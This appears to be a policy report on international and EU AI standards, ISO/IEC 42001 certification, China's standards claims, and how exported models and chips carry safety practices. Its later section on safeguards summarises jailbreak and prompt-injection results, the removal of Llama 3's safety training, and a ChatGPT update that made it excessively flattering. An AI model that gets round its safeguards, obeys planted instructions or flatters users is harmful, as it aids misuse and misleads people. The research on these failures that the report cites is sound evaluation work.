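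The draft goes to the participating countries for comments, and then to a ballot open to all the national bodies of ISO and IEC. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. For example, if the participating countries vote 21 to 9 in favour and ten other countries vote 8 to 2 in favour, the draft has the support of 70 percent of the participating countries but fails because 11 of the 40 votes, or 27.5 percent, are against it. If the comments lead to technical changes, the countries vote again on the final text. The whole process commonly takes about three years.

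Countries have the best opportunity to influence a standard in the working group, where having many skilled experts helps. By the time of the ballot, they are reacting to a text that others have written, and China and Luxembourg, whose national AI committee has 28 delegates, have one vote each. An expert's nationality can be a poor guide to whose interests they know best. SC 42's first chair, Wael William Diab, came to the post through the American standards body while working for Huawei.

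### How a voluntary standard gains force

Nobody has to follow an ISO standard just because it exists. Trade rules, buyers, certifiers and legislators can each give it more force.

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards. They may depart from a standard if it would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim, such as safety. The EU lost a case under this rule in 2002. It had reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish, although an international food standard let sellers use the name for other species if they added a qualifier, such as the country of origin. Peru, which sold a different species, complained, and the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in its favor.

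This rule probably has less force for AI. It covers goods, such as a medical scanner that contains AI. A chatbot that a Californian company provides over the internet may count as a service, and the WTO's rules on standards for services are weaker. The rule also constrains only governments that regulate, so it doesn't require a government with no technical regulation of AI to make anyone follow SC 42's standards.

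Buyers can impose standards on companies that no regulation covers. If a hospital or ministry makes a standard a condition of its contracts, it raises the revenue that depends on following the practice (R in the opening section's inequality). Certification makes this condition easy to check, because the buyer can ask for a certificate instead of inspecting the supplier. Legislators can also reward compliance. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, let companies accused of breaking it use compliance with either ISO/IEC 42001 (an SC 42 standard) or a framework from NIST (the American standards agency) as part of a legal defence. A 2025 Texas law offers a similar defence that refers to NIST's work.

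### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its work on AI. The organisation must adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, consider how its systems affect people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation has to justify leaving any of them out. An outside certifier examines the documents and interviews staff. If satisfied, it issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a check each year. Another SC 42 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers.

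The certificate is evidence about this management process but doesn't establish that any model is safe. Suppose two developers test whether their models could help a novice make a biological weapon. One hires specialists for three months and holds the model back if they find that it helps meaningfully. The other works through a short list of questions and sets a much looser threshold. Both could in principle obtain a certificate if they identified the risk, followed their own procedures and reviewed the results.

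A certificate also covers only the activities that the organisation chooses to include. The one that Amazon's cloud division announced in November 2024 covered four named services. Anthropic announced its own certificate in January 2025, but it had published a policy on testing its models for dangerous abilities before the standard existed, so the standard can't have caused the practice. The number of certificates therefore shows how many organisations have had their management checked by an outside body, but it is a poor measure of how well they test their models.

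NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers similar ground, but no one certifies compliance with it. Congress told NIST to write a voluntary framework, and the agency published it in January 2023 after public consultation. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" means setting policies and responsibilities, "map" means working out where a system will operate and what could go wrong, "measure" means testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" means deciding which to treat and how. In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI. The profile's twelve risks include easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons, so it comes closer to the testing norm than ISO/IEC 42001 does.

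Anyone can download the NIST framework for free. ISO and its members sell most of their standards, as ISO did when OSI was competing with TCP/IP. The Canadian edition of one 46-page SC 42 standard, CSA's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), costs €200 before tax. A free framework is easier for a small company to adopt, but the US government can change NIST's alone, which no single government can do to an ISO standard. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

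### Which countries gain influence

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that a country has more influence over international standards when its domestic standards system fits the international one. They call this fit "institutional complementarity" and argue that it can matter more than a country's economic power. ISO and IEC expect each country to send one body that speaks for all its interests. Many European countries have long organised their domestic standards work this way, whereas in the United States hundreds of private organisations write competing standards for different industries. A German company can therefore learn early about an international proposal and feed its views into a single national position, while an American company may hear about it late or find that its own country's organisations disagree.

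They compared product standards with international accounting rules, where the positions were reversed. The United States had one authoritative accounting body, while European arrangements were more fragmented, and American companies had the advantage. This strengthens the argument because it suggests the benefit came from the fit between institutions, not simply from being European.

For AI, the theory predicts that Europe and China will do well in SC 42, and that the United States will do less well than its companies' technical lead would suggest. China's centralised system, in which a state agency coordinates companies and research institutes, fits the structure of one body per country. Büthe and Mattli would expect China's large presence in SC 42, although that presence doesn't necessarily give it influence.

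The theory fits the American record less well. The American National Standards Institute runs SC 42's secretariat, and the committee's first chair came from the American side. A secretariat is supposed to be neutral, but holding it shows that the fragmented American system could organise itself for a subject that mattered to its industry. Large American companies can also join national standards bodies in Europe through their subsidiaries, so they don't depend on effective American representation.

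In 2024, Europe's AI standards committee declined to develop two key AI Act standards jointly with ISO and IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). If European interests had already prevailed in SC 42, Europe would have had less need to write its own texts. But even a very influential Europe might not have persuaded the United States, Japan and China to write the duties of an EU law into an international standard. Büthe and Mattli's theory is about who gets their way within an international committee, and it is less useful for explaining when a large market will work outside one.

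### China's 78 standards

In November 2026, China's market regulator said the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that 29 are foundational, covering areas such as data governance, security and human-computer interaction. The other 49 are for specific sectors, such as manufacturing and smart cities. According to People's Daily Overseas Edition's *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (2026), nearly 400 Chinese experts have registered for AI work in ISO and IEC. SC 42, the two bodies' joint subcommittee on AI, accounts for 155 registrations, which may count some people more than once, and Chinese experts lead two of its five working groups.

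The total appears to include drafts and recently approved projects as well as finished standards, and the regulator did not say how many of these ISO and IEC had published. The examples in the two articles and the Luxembourg data sheet show how much the standards vary in status.

| Chinese-led work | Subject | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5259-4 | Managing the quality of data for machine learning | Published (2024) |
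| City information models | Combining data from different smart-city systems | Published |
| Predictive maintenance, part 1 | Using AI to maintain industrial equipment | Published |
| Smart water management (two standards) | General guidelines and data management | Published |
| Affective computing (several standards) | Systems that recognise people's emotions | Final draft |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Addressing risks in generative AI | In development |
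| City operations and smart warehousing | Using AI to run cities and warehouses | Approved as projects |
| Security of large models in use | Attacks such as prompt injection and data leaks between customers | Proposed |

The published standards led by China mostly concern data and industrial uses. The projects closest to the safety of advanced models, on generative AI risks and on attacks against large models, are unfinished. China could still have an important effect on them, because leading a project lets it write the first draft. But other countries will comment and vote on the text before publication, so leading a project doesn't let China decide the contents alone.

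The same announcement's second figure of 78, which is easy to confuse with the first, is the number of Chinese national standards the government is having translated into 12 languages. Translation makes the standards easier for a ministry in Laos or Cambodia to adopt, but it doesn't make them ISO standards.

ISO/IEC 5259-4 is the clearest example in the People's Daily article about whether anyone abroad is using the standards that China has led. Fan Kefeng, a deputy head of China's electronics standards institute, told the paper that the relevant EU bodies had adopted the standard and that it had become an important technical reference for assessing compliance in the EU.

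The first part of his claim is broadly correct. The European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), records that CEN, one of Europe's standards bodies, approved the text without modification on 18 May 2025. CEN is a private association, not an EU institution, and its rules required standards bodies in 34 countries, including the UK, Switzerland and Türkiye, to make the text a national standard by that November. Canada had adopted it two months before Europe. Europe also adopted parts 1 to 3 of the same series, as the catalogue of the Estonian standards body EVS (2025) shows, so it did not single out the Chinese-led part.

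The claim about compliance is much weaker. A company can follow ISO/IEC 5259-4 in Europe, but as of October 2026 doing so gave it no special standing under the AI Act. The European committee is writing its own standard for that purpose, prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets. prEN 18284 may borrow from the Chinese-led text, which would give ISO/IEC 5259-4 some indirect legal importance. Adoption in 34 national catalogues shows that the standard has spread formally, but not that any company has changed how it handles data.

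*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that if China's approach to AI governance and standards spreads, Chinese companies will find it easier to export their models and American companies will face higher costs. It concedes that Chinese engagement may have been "more performative than substantive", but holds that China would still gain diplomatically. There is better evidence for the effort the paper describes than for the effects it predicts. China failed to make WAPI a world standard but got some Chinese technology into 3GPP's standards, so counting proposals and experts is not enough to predict what foreign companies will use.

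### How a standard becomes part of EU law

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set out broad requirements and left the technical detail to European standards bodies. The AI Act follows this model for high-risk systems. For example, it requires them to be appropriately accurate but doesn't specify how to measure the accuracy of software that sorts job applications.

The European Commission asked CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, for detailed standards. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The two bodies' joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts, and Denmark's national standards body, Danish Standards, runs its secretariat. National bodies collect public comments on each draft and normally hold a formal vote. The Commission then compares the finished text with the law and, if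 it is satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

A text becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect only once the Commission cites it. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard complies with the legal requirements the standard covers, so the burden of proof moves from the company to the authorities. A company may still use another method, but it must show that the method satisfies the law. Following the standard instead lowers both its compliance costs and its expected penalty.

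Europe prefers to use international standards where they fit, and ISO/IEC 42001 was the obvious candidate for the AI Act's quality management requirement for providers. But the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had ruled the standard unsuitable because its aims and understanding of risk differed from the Act's. ISO's management standards usually define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. By ISO's definition, a company could manage the risk from a discriminatory recruitment tool well by protecting itself from lawsuits, even if the tool kept rejecting applicants unfairly.

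JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026 as the first standard in support of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), it gained legal effect on 14 October. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers an organisation's processes, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. It can help authorities see whether a provider has a testing procedure, but it doesn't provide the test itself.

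EN 18286 will reach some countries where the AI Act doesn't apply, because CEN's members outside the EU must also adopt European standards. A British company can buy it as a British standard, though following it has no legal effect in Britain. British companies' use of it will help test whether standards committees spread AI norms independently of the law. If companies follow it only for products they sell in the EU, the AI Act will have caused them to adopt it.

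The harmonised standards now in preparation also leave out the most capable general-purpose models. By October 2026, the Commission had not asked for standards on these models and instead pointed their providers to the Code of Practice. Standards committees have therefore not formally begun work on a common European test for dangerous abilities.

### Why the standards were late

The European Commission first requested standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which JTC 21 missed. The Commission issued an updated request in June 2025 with a deadline of August, which the committee also missed. By October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard in force under the Act.

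The first request came more than a year before the Act's publication, so experts were trying to write detailed rules for requirements that legislators could still change. JTC 21 also had to fit fundamental rights into a system that Europe had built around product safety, the mismatch that Almada and Radu had criticised.

Writing new European texts took more work than adopting SC 42's would have. In February 2025, the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. These problems matter because the Commission can't cite a standard that leaves so much to a company's discretion that the company could meet it without meeting the law. The review also helped the committee's experts understand what the Commission expected.

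Large committees that seek consensus are slow. More than 160 people attended the plenary meeting in Norway in May 2025, with observers from Canada and Japan, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work by letting small groups of experts finish the delayed drafts and letting some standards skip the final vote. This can save months, but it gives consumer groups and small companies less opportunity to object to late changes.

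Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) described the status of the draft standards in July 2026. Those on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were out for public consultation. The committee was working through comments on the computer vision draft. It had sent the drafts on bias and data quality to the Commission and expected them to go out for consultation in September. The duties that these standards were meant to explain would have started to apply on 2 August.

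### How the delay changed the law

In November 2025, the Commission proposed to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards. The duties would have applied a fixed number of months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other suitable tools were ready, with a final date in case they never were (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). The European Parliament and the Council of member states' governments chose fixed dates instead.

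| High-risk systems | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after tools were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after tools were ready, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

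Under the proposal, the date a public law began to apply would have depended partly on how fast a private committee worked. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that the tools were ready, the duties for recruitment software would have applied from 1 July. Each month's delay in the standards would have given companies another month without the duties, up to the final date. Companies that dislike the duties also help to write the standards, so they would have had an incentive to delay the standards, even if nobody acted on it. The fixed dates removed that incentive.

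Industry groups disagreed about the timing. Niestadt reports that telecommunications companies wanted the duties to start a year after the standards were in place, and an association of small businesses also wanted to link the dates to standards. CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, asked for the fixed dates that became law. The European consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about the delay itself.

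*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the duties for recruitment software and similar systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have applied. According to its recitals, delays in producing standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements made the burden on companies heavier than legislators had expected. Late standards were thus an important reason for the postponement, but companies and the US government had also been pressing the EU to relax its digital rules.

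The delay may have a lasting effect on products released in the meantime. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems in the listed uses that are already on the market before December 2027 must meet the requirements only if their providers substantially modify them afterwards. (Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.) A company that releases recruitment software in November 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged could therefore avoid the requirements for years. The delay gave companies 16 more months to release such systems.

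Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 also requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and other product laws together. A medical device maker could then follow one set of documents instead of two. This should lower its costs eventually, but it gives the committees more to write. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU has mainly given itself more time. That criticism will look stronger if the remaining standards are still unfinished in late 2027, because legislators will then have to choose between applying the duties without them and postponing again.

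### Do large companies dominate the committees?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, says a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. In January 2025, it reported that 55 percent of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. It complained to the Ombudsman that July, asking that the Commission publish experts' affiliations and introduce rules on balanced membership.

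The Commission replied by citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group began in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may conflict less than they appear to, because a self-employed consultant could be an "independent" in one and a business representative in the other.

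Outsiders can't settle the question, because CEN and CENELEC keep experts' affiliations confidential. Even Commission staff can see only which national body appointed each expert. A count of members would also miss differences in effort. An employee paid by their company to attend every meeting and draft text between meetings will probably have more influence than a volunteer who attends twice a year.

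The Commission defends including companies mainly on the grounds that standards need people who know how companies build AI systems, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. This is a good argument for including them, because a committee without developers might ask for a test that nobody can run, or one that a company can pass without making its product safer. The Commission adds that its usual conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI providers altogether.

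However, some of the committee's decisions don't depend mainly on technical knowledge. Suppose a recruitment system wrongly rejects 4 percent of qualified men and 6 percent of qualified women. Engineers can measure those rates and estimate what it would take to bring them closer together, but they have no special authority to decide whether a gap of two percentage points is acceptable. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* similarly says that the standards bodies will have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights.

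Consumer, labour and small-business groups do take part in the process. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps fund this through annual grants for standards work of all kinds, which average €1.37 million for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade union confederation. According to the Commission's own evaluation, these groups still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

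The fate of ISO/IEC 42001 counts against the strongest version of the charge. Large companies that already held certificates would have saved money if Europe had accepted them as proof of compliance, but Europe did not. However, the Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, so the case is stronger evidence that the Commission can check the committees' work than that the committees are balanced. SC 42 has no equivalent reviewer. If large companies weakened an ISO standard, the main safeguard would be the votes of national bodies, in which the same companies may take part.

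The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. It also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. Publishing affiliations would not require the committees to exclude anyone, so the Commission's argument about expertise is not a reason to keep affiliations secret. The Commission also argued that the standards bodies are private organisations with their own rules, and that disclosing members and documents might affect CEN and CENELEC's business model, which relies partly on selling the standards.

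## Whether exported AI systems carry their makers' safety practices

A country can also acquire safety practices by buying AI systems that already contain them, without passing a law or adopting a standard. The US government hopes to spread American practices this way. President Trump's July 2025 executive order on AI exports aims to ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", according to CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime to push adoption*. In April 2026, the under secretary of commerce for international trade said he wanted the world's AI infrastructure to rest on "American technology, standards, and values", according to the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026).

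Lu and Winter-Levy (2025) argue in *The Other AI Race* that a country's first AI supplier may keep its position for years, because data centres, software and trained staff are expensive to replace. American companies could use that position to spread safeguards against misuse and stricter security for data centres. Washington would have more influence when other governments write rules on privacy and model safety, and it could cut off adversaries if necessary. Lu and Winter-Levy thought the United States had limited time to do this, because at the time only it could export advanced chips in large quantities.

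Switching costs would help a supplier keep its customers, but they wouldn't stop it from changing its safety practices. If an American company weakened its safeguards, a customer who couldn't easily leave would have to accept the weaker version.

Even supporters of promoting American AI exports doubt that sales alone will spread good practice. *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the United States should embed its technology and standards abroad before credible alternatives emerge. But it warns that companies left to themselves may prefer quick sales to lasting integration and security. It therefore recommends that the government organise exporters, help finance projects and persuade buyers to align their standards.

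### China's case for open models

The Chinese government makes a similar argument but puts more weight on access. In April 2025, Xi Jinping called on China to cooperate internationally on AI and help countries in the Global South improve their technological capabilities. That July, the government published an action plan for global AI governance that supported open-source development and help for poorer countries, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. Open-weight models fit this argument because a ministry that has downloaded one can keep using it without a foreign company's permission.

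Lu and Winter-Levy, who want American exports to succeed, concede that Chinese suppliers have several advantages. In Southeast Asia, Chinese cloud services typically cost 20 to 40 percent less than American ones. Alibaba says its Qwen3 models support 119 languages and dialects, compared with 12 for Meta's Llama 4. Chinese state banks also lend for digital infrastructure with few explicit conditions.

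These advantages may win customers for China, but some of them come from letting customers use the product as they like. A supplier that attracts buyers this way is poorly placed to insist that they test it.

### What travels with each product

An exported AI product may be a service that runs on the supplier's computers, a file that the customer downloads, or the chips that models run on. The supplier keeps a different amount of control in each case.

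| Product | What arrives with it | What the customer can change | What the supplier can do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Trained refusals, filters, monitoring and usage rules | Only what the supplier allows | Update it, or cut off a customer |
| Open-weight model | Trained refusals and a licence | Almost everything | Publish a new version, but not recall the old one |
| Chip sold without conditions | Nothing that governs how models behave | How it uses the chip | Refuse further sales |
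| Chip sold with conditions | Whatever the seller or its government requires | Whatever the conditions leave open | Inspect, and refuse further sales |

Of all exported AI systems, hosted models carry the most of their makers' safety practices. When someone in Nairobi sends a request to an American chatbot, the supplier's filters can examine both the request and the answer, and the supplier can close the account if it finds misuse. None of this requires a Kenyan law. The supplier can also correct a mistake everywhere at once. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and began withdrawing it within days, so users got the earlier version back without doing anything.

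The supplier can use the same control to weaken safeguards or to vary them by customer. In June 2025, Anthropic introduced models that refuse fewer requests involving classified material, for use by American national security agencies. A foreign government that buys a system for its own data centre may want to keep the supplier from monitoring how it uses the model. The supplier's usage rules become harder to enforce as the buyer gains independence.

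Hosted models also spread a safety norm in a limited sense, because they bring the supplier's protections to users but don't make other developers adopt the practices behind them. For example, thousands of companies in Seoul could build products on an American model that its developer had tested for dangerous abilities, while a Korean developer released its own model untested.

An open-weight model comes with the refusals its developer trained into it, but a customer can remove them. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Dmitrii Volkov stripped the safety training from one version of Meta's Llama 3 in a minute on a single chip, and from a much larger version in half an hour. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer usually cannot see what people do with a copy on their own machines.

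Some safeguards built in during training are harder to undo after a model is downloaded. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of a set of fairly small models. The models still did poorly on tasks involving such threats after the researchers tried to teach them the missing material with 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text. The protection was incomplete, however, because the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

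Customers can also remove rules that the developer's government wanted. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese original avoided, such as those about Tiananmen Square. Companies that host an open-weight model can also add protections. When Microsoft offered R1 to its cloud customers in January 2025, it tested the model itself and supplied its own content filter.

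Exported chips spread safety practices even less than exported AI systems do. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips designed by Nvidia, an American company. Using the chips did not require DeepSeek to run the safety tests that American developers run, because nobody had made those tests a condition of the sale.

### How well the safeguards work

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. In another test, agents built on the same DeepSeek model were twelve times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious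 instructions planted by an attacker.

The gap is large, but it doesn't measure the effect of openness. One of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was open-weight too, and DeepSeek may have put less work into training its models to refuse. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad.

In November 2025, researchers at Cisco found that eight open-weight models differed widely in how well they resisted conversations that led gradually to a harmful request. The attacks succeeded about 26 percent of the time against a small version of Google's Gemma 3 and 93 percent against Large 2, from the French company Mistral. People could download both models, so openness can't explain the gap. Size may be part of the reason, since the Gemma version was far smaller and less capable.

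Safeguards on hosted models can fail too. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested. However, its experts needed more than seven hours to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for a model released six months earlier. During hours of failed attempts, a company hosting the model may also notice the attacker and close the account. With an open-weight model, an attacker can work undisturbed or retrain the model instead of jailbreaking it.

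CAISI and Cisco tested the open-weight models as released, with the refusals still in place. Their results are therefore a better guide to what an ordinary customer receives than to what a determined attacker could do. Developers have replaced most of these models since 2025, so the exact percentages are out of date.

### Which models people use

Estimates of how far American and Chinese models have spread depend on whether they count downloads, use or spending.

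| What was counted | Period | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face, the main library of open-weight models | Year to August 2025 | 15.8% | 17.1% |
| Text processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models | Year to November 2025 | Most of the rest | About 13%, counting open-weight models only |
| Companies' spending on access to models, from a survey of American businesses | 2025 | 88% for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together | About 1% of use |

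The download figures come from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Hugging Face and elsewhere. Independent developers and other groups accounted for most of the remaining downloads. Downloads show interest in a model but don't measure how many people use it, since one person may download it repeatedly for automated tests and a company may download it once and serve a million customers.

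OpenRouter's traffic is a more direct measure of use, but its customers are mostly developers who like to compare models, and many people use ChatGPT or a cloud company's service instead. Chinese open-weight models rose from about 1 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025. In one week of February 2026, Chinese models processed more text than American models for the first time on its public rankings. American and other non-Chinese companies host many of these models, so this traffic doesn't necessarily pass through the model makers' own filters.

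The spending figures come from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. They cover American businesses, so they don't measure which suppliers earn the most in Africa or Southeast Asia. A supplier that charges low prices also has a smaller share of revenue than of use, and a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines may pay the developer nothing.

Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 DeepSeek had 89 percent of the market in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. It also estimated that DeepSeek had more than 10 percent in several African countries, including Ethiopia and Zimbabwe, and little use in North America and Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer their services in China, Belarus, Cuba or Russia, so American companies' own restrictions probably account for part of DeepSeek's lead there.

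App downloads suggest a much broader spread. DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in 140 markets in the weeks after its release, and people had downloaded it more than 125 million times by July 2025, according to Lu and Winter-Levy. But many people try a new app and then stop using it.

The American lead is largest in paid hosted services and the data centres behind them, where the supplier keeps the most control. Lu and Winter-Levy estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 59 percent of the world's capacity in very large data centres. Chinese models do best in downloads, where the developer keeps the least control. American companies are therefore better placed to bring their safeguards to customers abroad, but customers who find those safeguards inconvenient have a cheap alternative in downloadable Chinese models.

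### The American AI Exports Program

The July 2025 order directed the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of American AI. Each package must include hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security measures, and applications for uses such as health care or farming. Commerce began asking companies for information that October, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Axios reported in March 2026 that the programme had faced delays and occasional confusion (*Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase*).

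Groups of companies submitted 78 applications during the April to June 2026 application window, the International Trade Administration announced in July (*Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). A Commerce official told Congress that this was probably three times his department's estimate (*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026).

In November, Commerce chose its first 33 packages. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) reports that 19 companies lead them. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a "menu" from which US officials will offer the packages to foreign buyers. The companies get faster export reviews and priority referrals for government finance, but no guarantee of a sale. A second route opened on 30 November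 for groups pursuing a particular deal. These groups need to supply only the layers the buyer wants.

The US Commerce Department now calls this the American SI Exports Program. A later executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, so official documents from 2026 use both names for the same programme.

The programme sets some security terms but does not specifically require applicants to test models for dangerous abilities. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) told applicants to describe how they would protect privacy and secure their software and AI systems. Applicants also had to say which American cybersecurity standards, or comparable frameworks suited to the target market, these measures would meet. Reviewers would consider the cybersecurity design and any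 risks related to who would use the system and for what.

A package could meet these terms by encrypting data, controlling who can log in and fixing software flaws promptly. The call did not require applicants to say in advance whether the developer had checked if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it would keep safeguards against misuse switched on. Officials could have raised these questions during the broad review of national security risks.

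The rules are more specific about who owns the technology. A model's owner generally has to be at least 51 percent American, and the programme excludes open-weight models from developers in China and other "countries of concern". But a French developer's open-weight model could qualify if an American company deployed, secured and supported it. In exceptional cases, a foreign company's model may be included in a package for that company's home country. An "American" package can therefore contain a model whose developer followed another country's safety practices, or hardly any.

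Many of the models on offer probably come from developers that would test them even without the programme. Salesforce's package, for example, combines its own models with other companies' and runs them on its own cloud platform. Customers abroad may benefit from the tests and filters these suppliers already had, and the programme could add more such customers. It would then spread the suppliers' existing practices, whatever they are.

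It may not even do that if the companies would have made the same sales without help. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the government to use the programme for economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. In their earlier article, Lu and Winter-Levy proposed asking buyers, in return for support, for narrow commitments on export controls, data-centre security and the removal of Chinese networking equipment from sensitive systems. The government could ask exporters for test results in the same way. It would then act as a gatekeeper, rewarding exporters that comply with advocacy and financing.

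Checking compliance would also take staff. The Foreign Commercial Service, which leads the programme's work overseas, has about 200 staff and works in roughly a third of American diplomatic posts. Its job is to help companies sell their products, so it is not well placed to inspect them.

### Conditions on the supply of chips

The US government attaches conditions to the advanced chip exports it controls. On 23 November 2026, it agreed to allow up to 300,000 chips to go to Qatar by the end of 2028, one third for a national AI company and the rest for data centres that American companies run there. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the deal sets requirements for physical security, remote access and customer identity checks, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance. The announcement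 mentions no requirement to test the models that customers train or run on the chips.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect four days earlier, applies similar checks much more widely. Since 2009, the bureau had held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could therefore rent time on them in another country, which the new rule is meant to stop.

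Under the rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere, that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that more than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea.

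Sellers and data centres must investigate who their customers are and who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. A data centre that starts to serve such a company after buying the chips also needs a licence. Data centres already serving one have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, or they may lose access to future exports.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for users with headquarters in the United States, if the seller reports the transaction. A Malaysian company building a data centre in Johor would need its supplier to get a licence, while an American company building there might not. If the American company then rented a large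 amount of computing power to a Chinese firm, the remote-access licence requirement would apply.

A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of those chips. At 40 percent of their peak speed, they would take about 13 months to reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A company with fewer chips could do useful work, but it would struggle to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

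The bureau justifies the rule partly on the grounds that advanced models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Developers test their models for some of the same dangers. The rule restricts who can use the chips but does not specify how permitted customers should test their models. A Brazilian or French company could rent thousands of chips, train a model and release it untested without breaking the rule's remote-access provisions. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social networks, because the bureau does not consider them the same kind of threat to national security.

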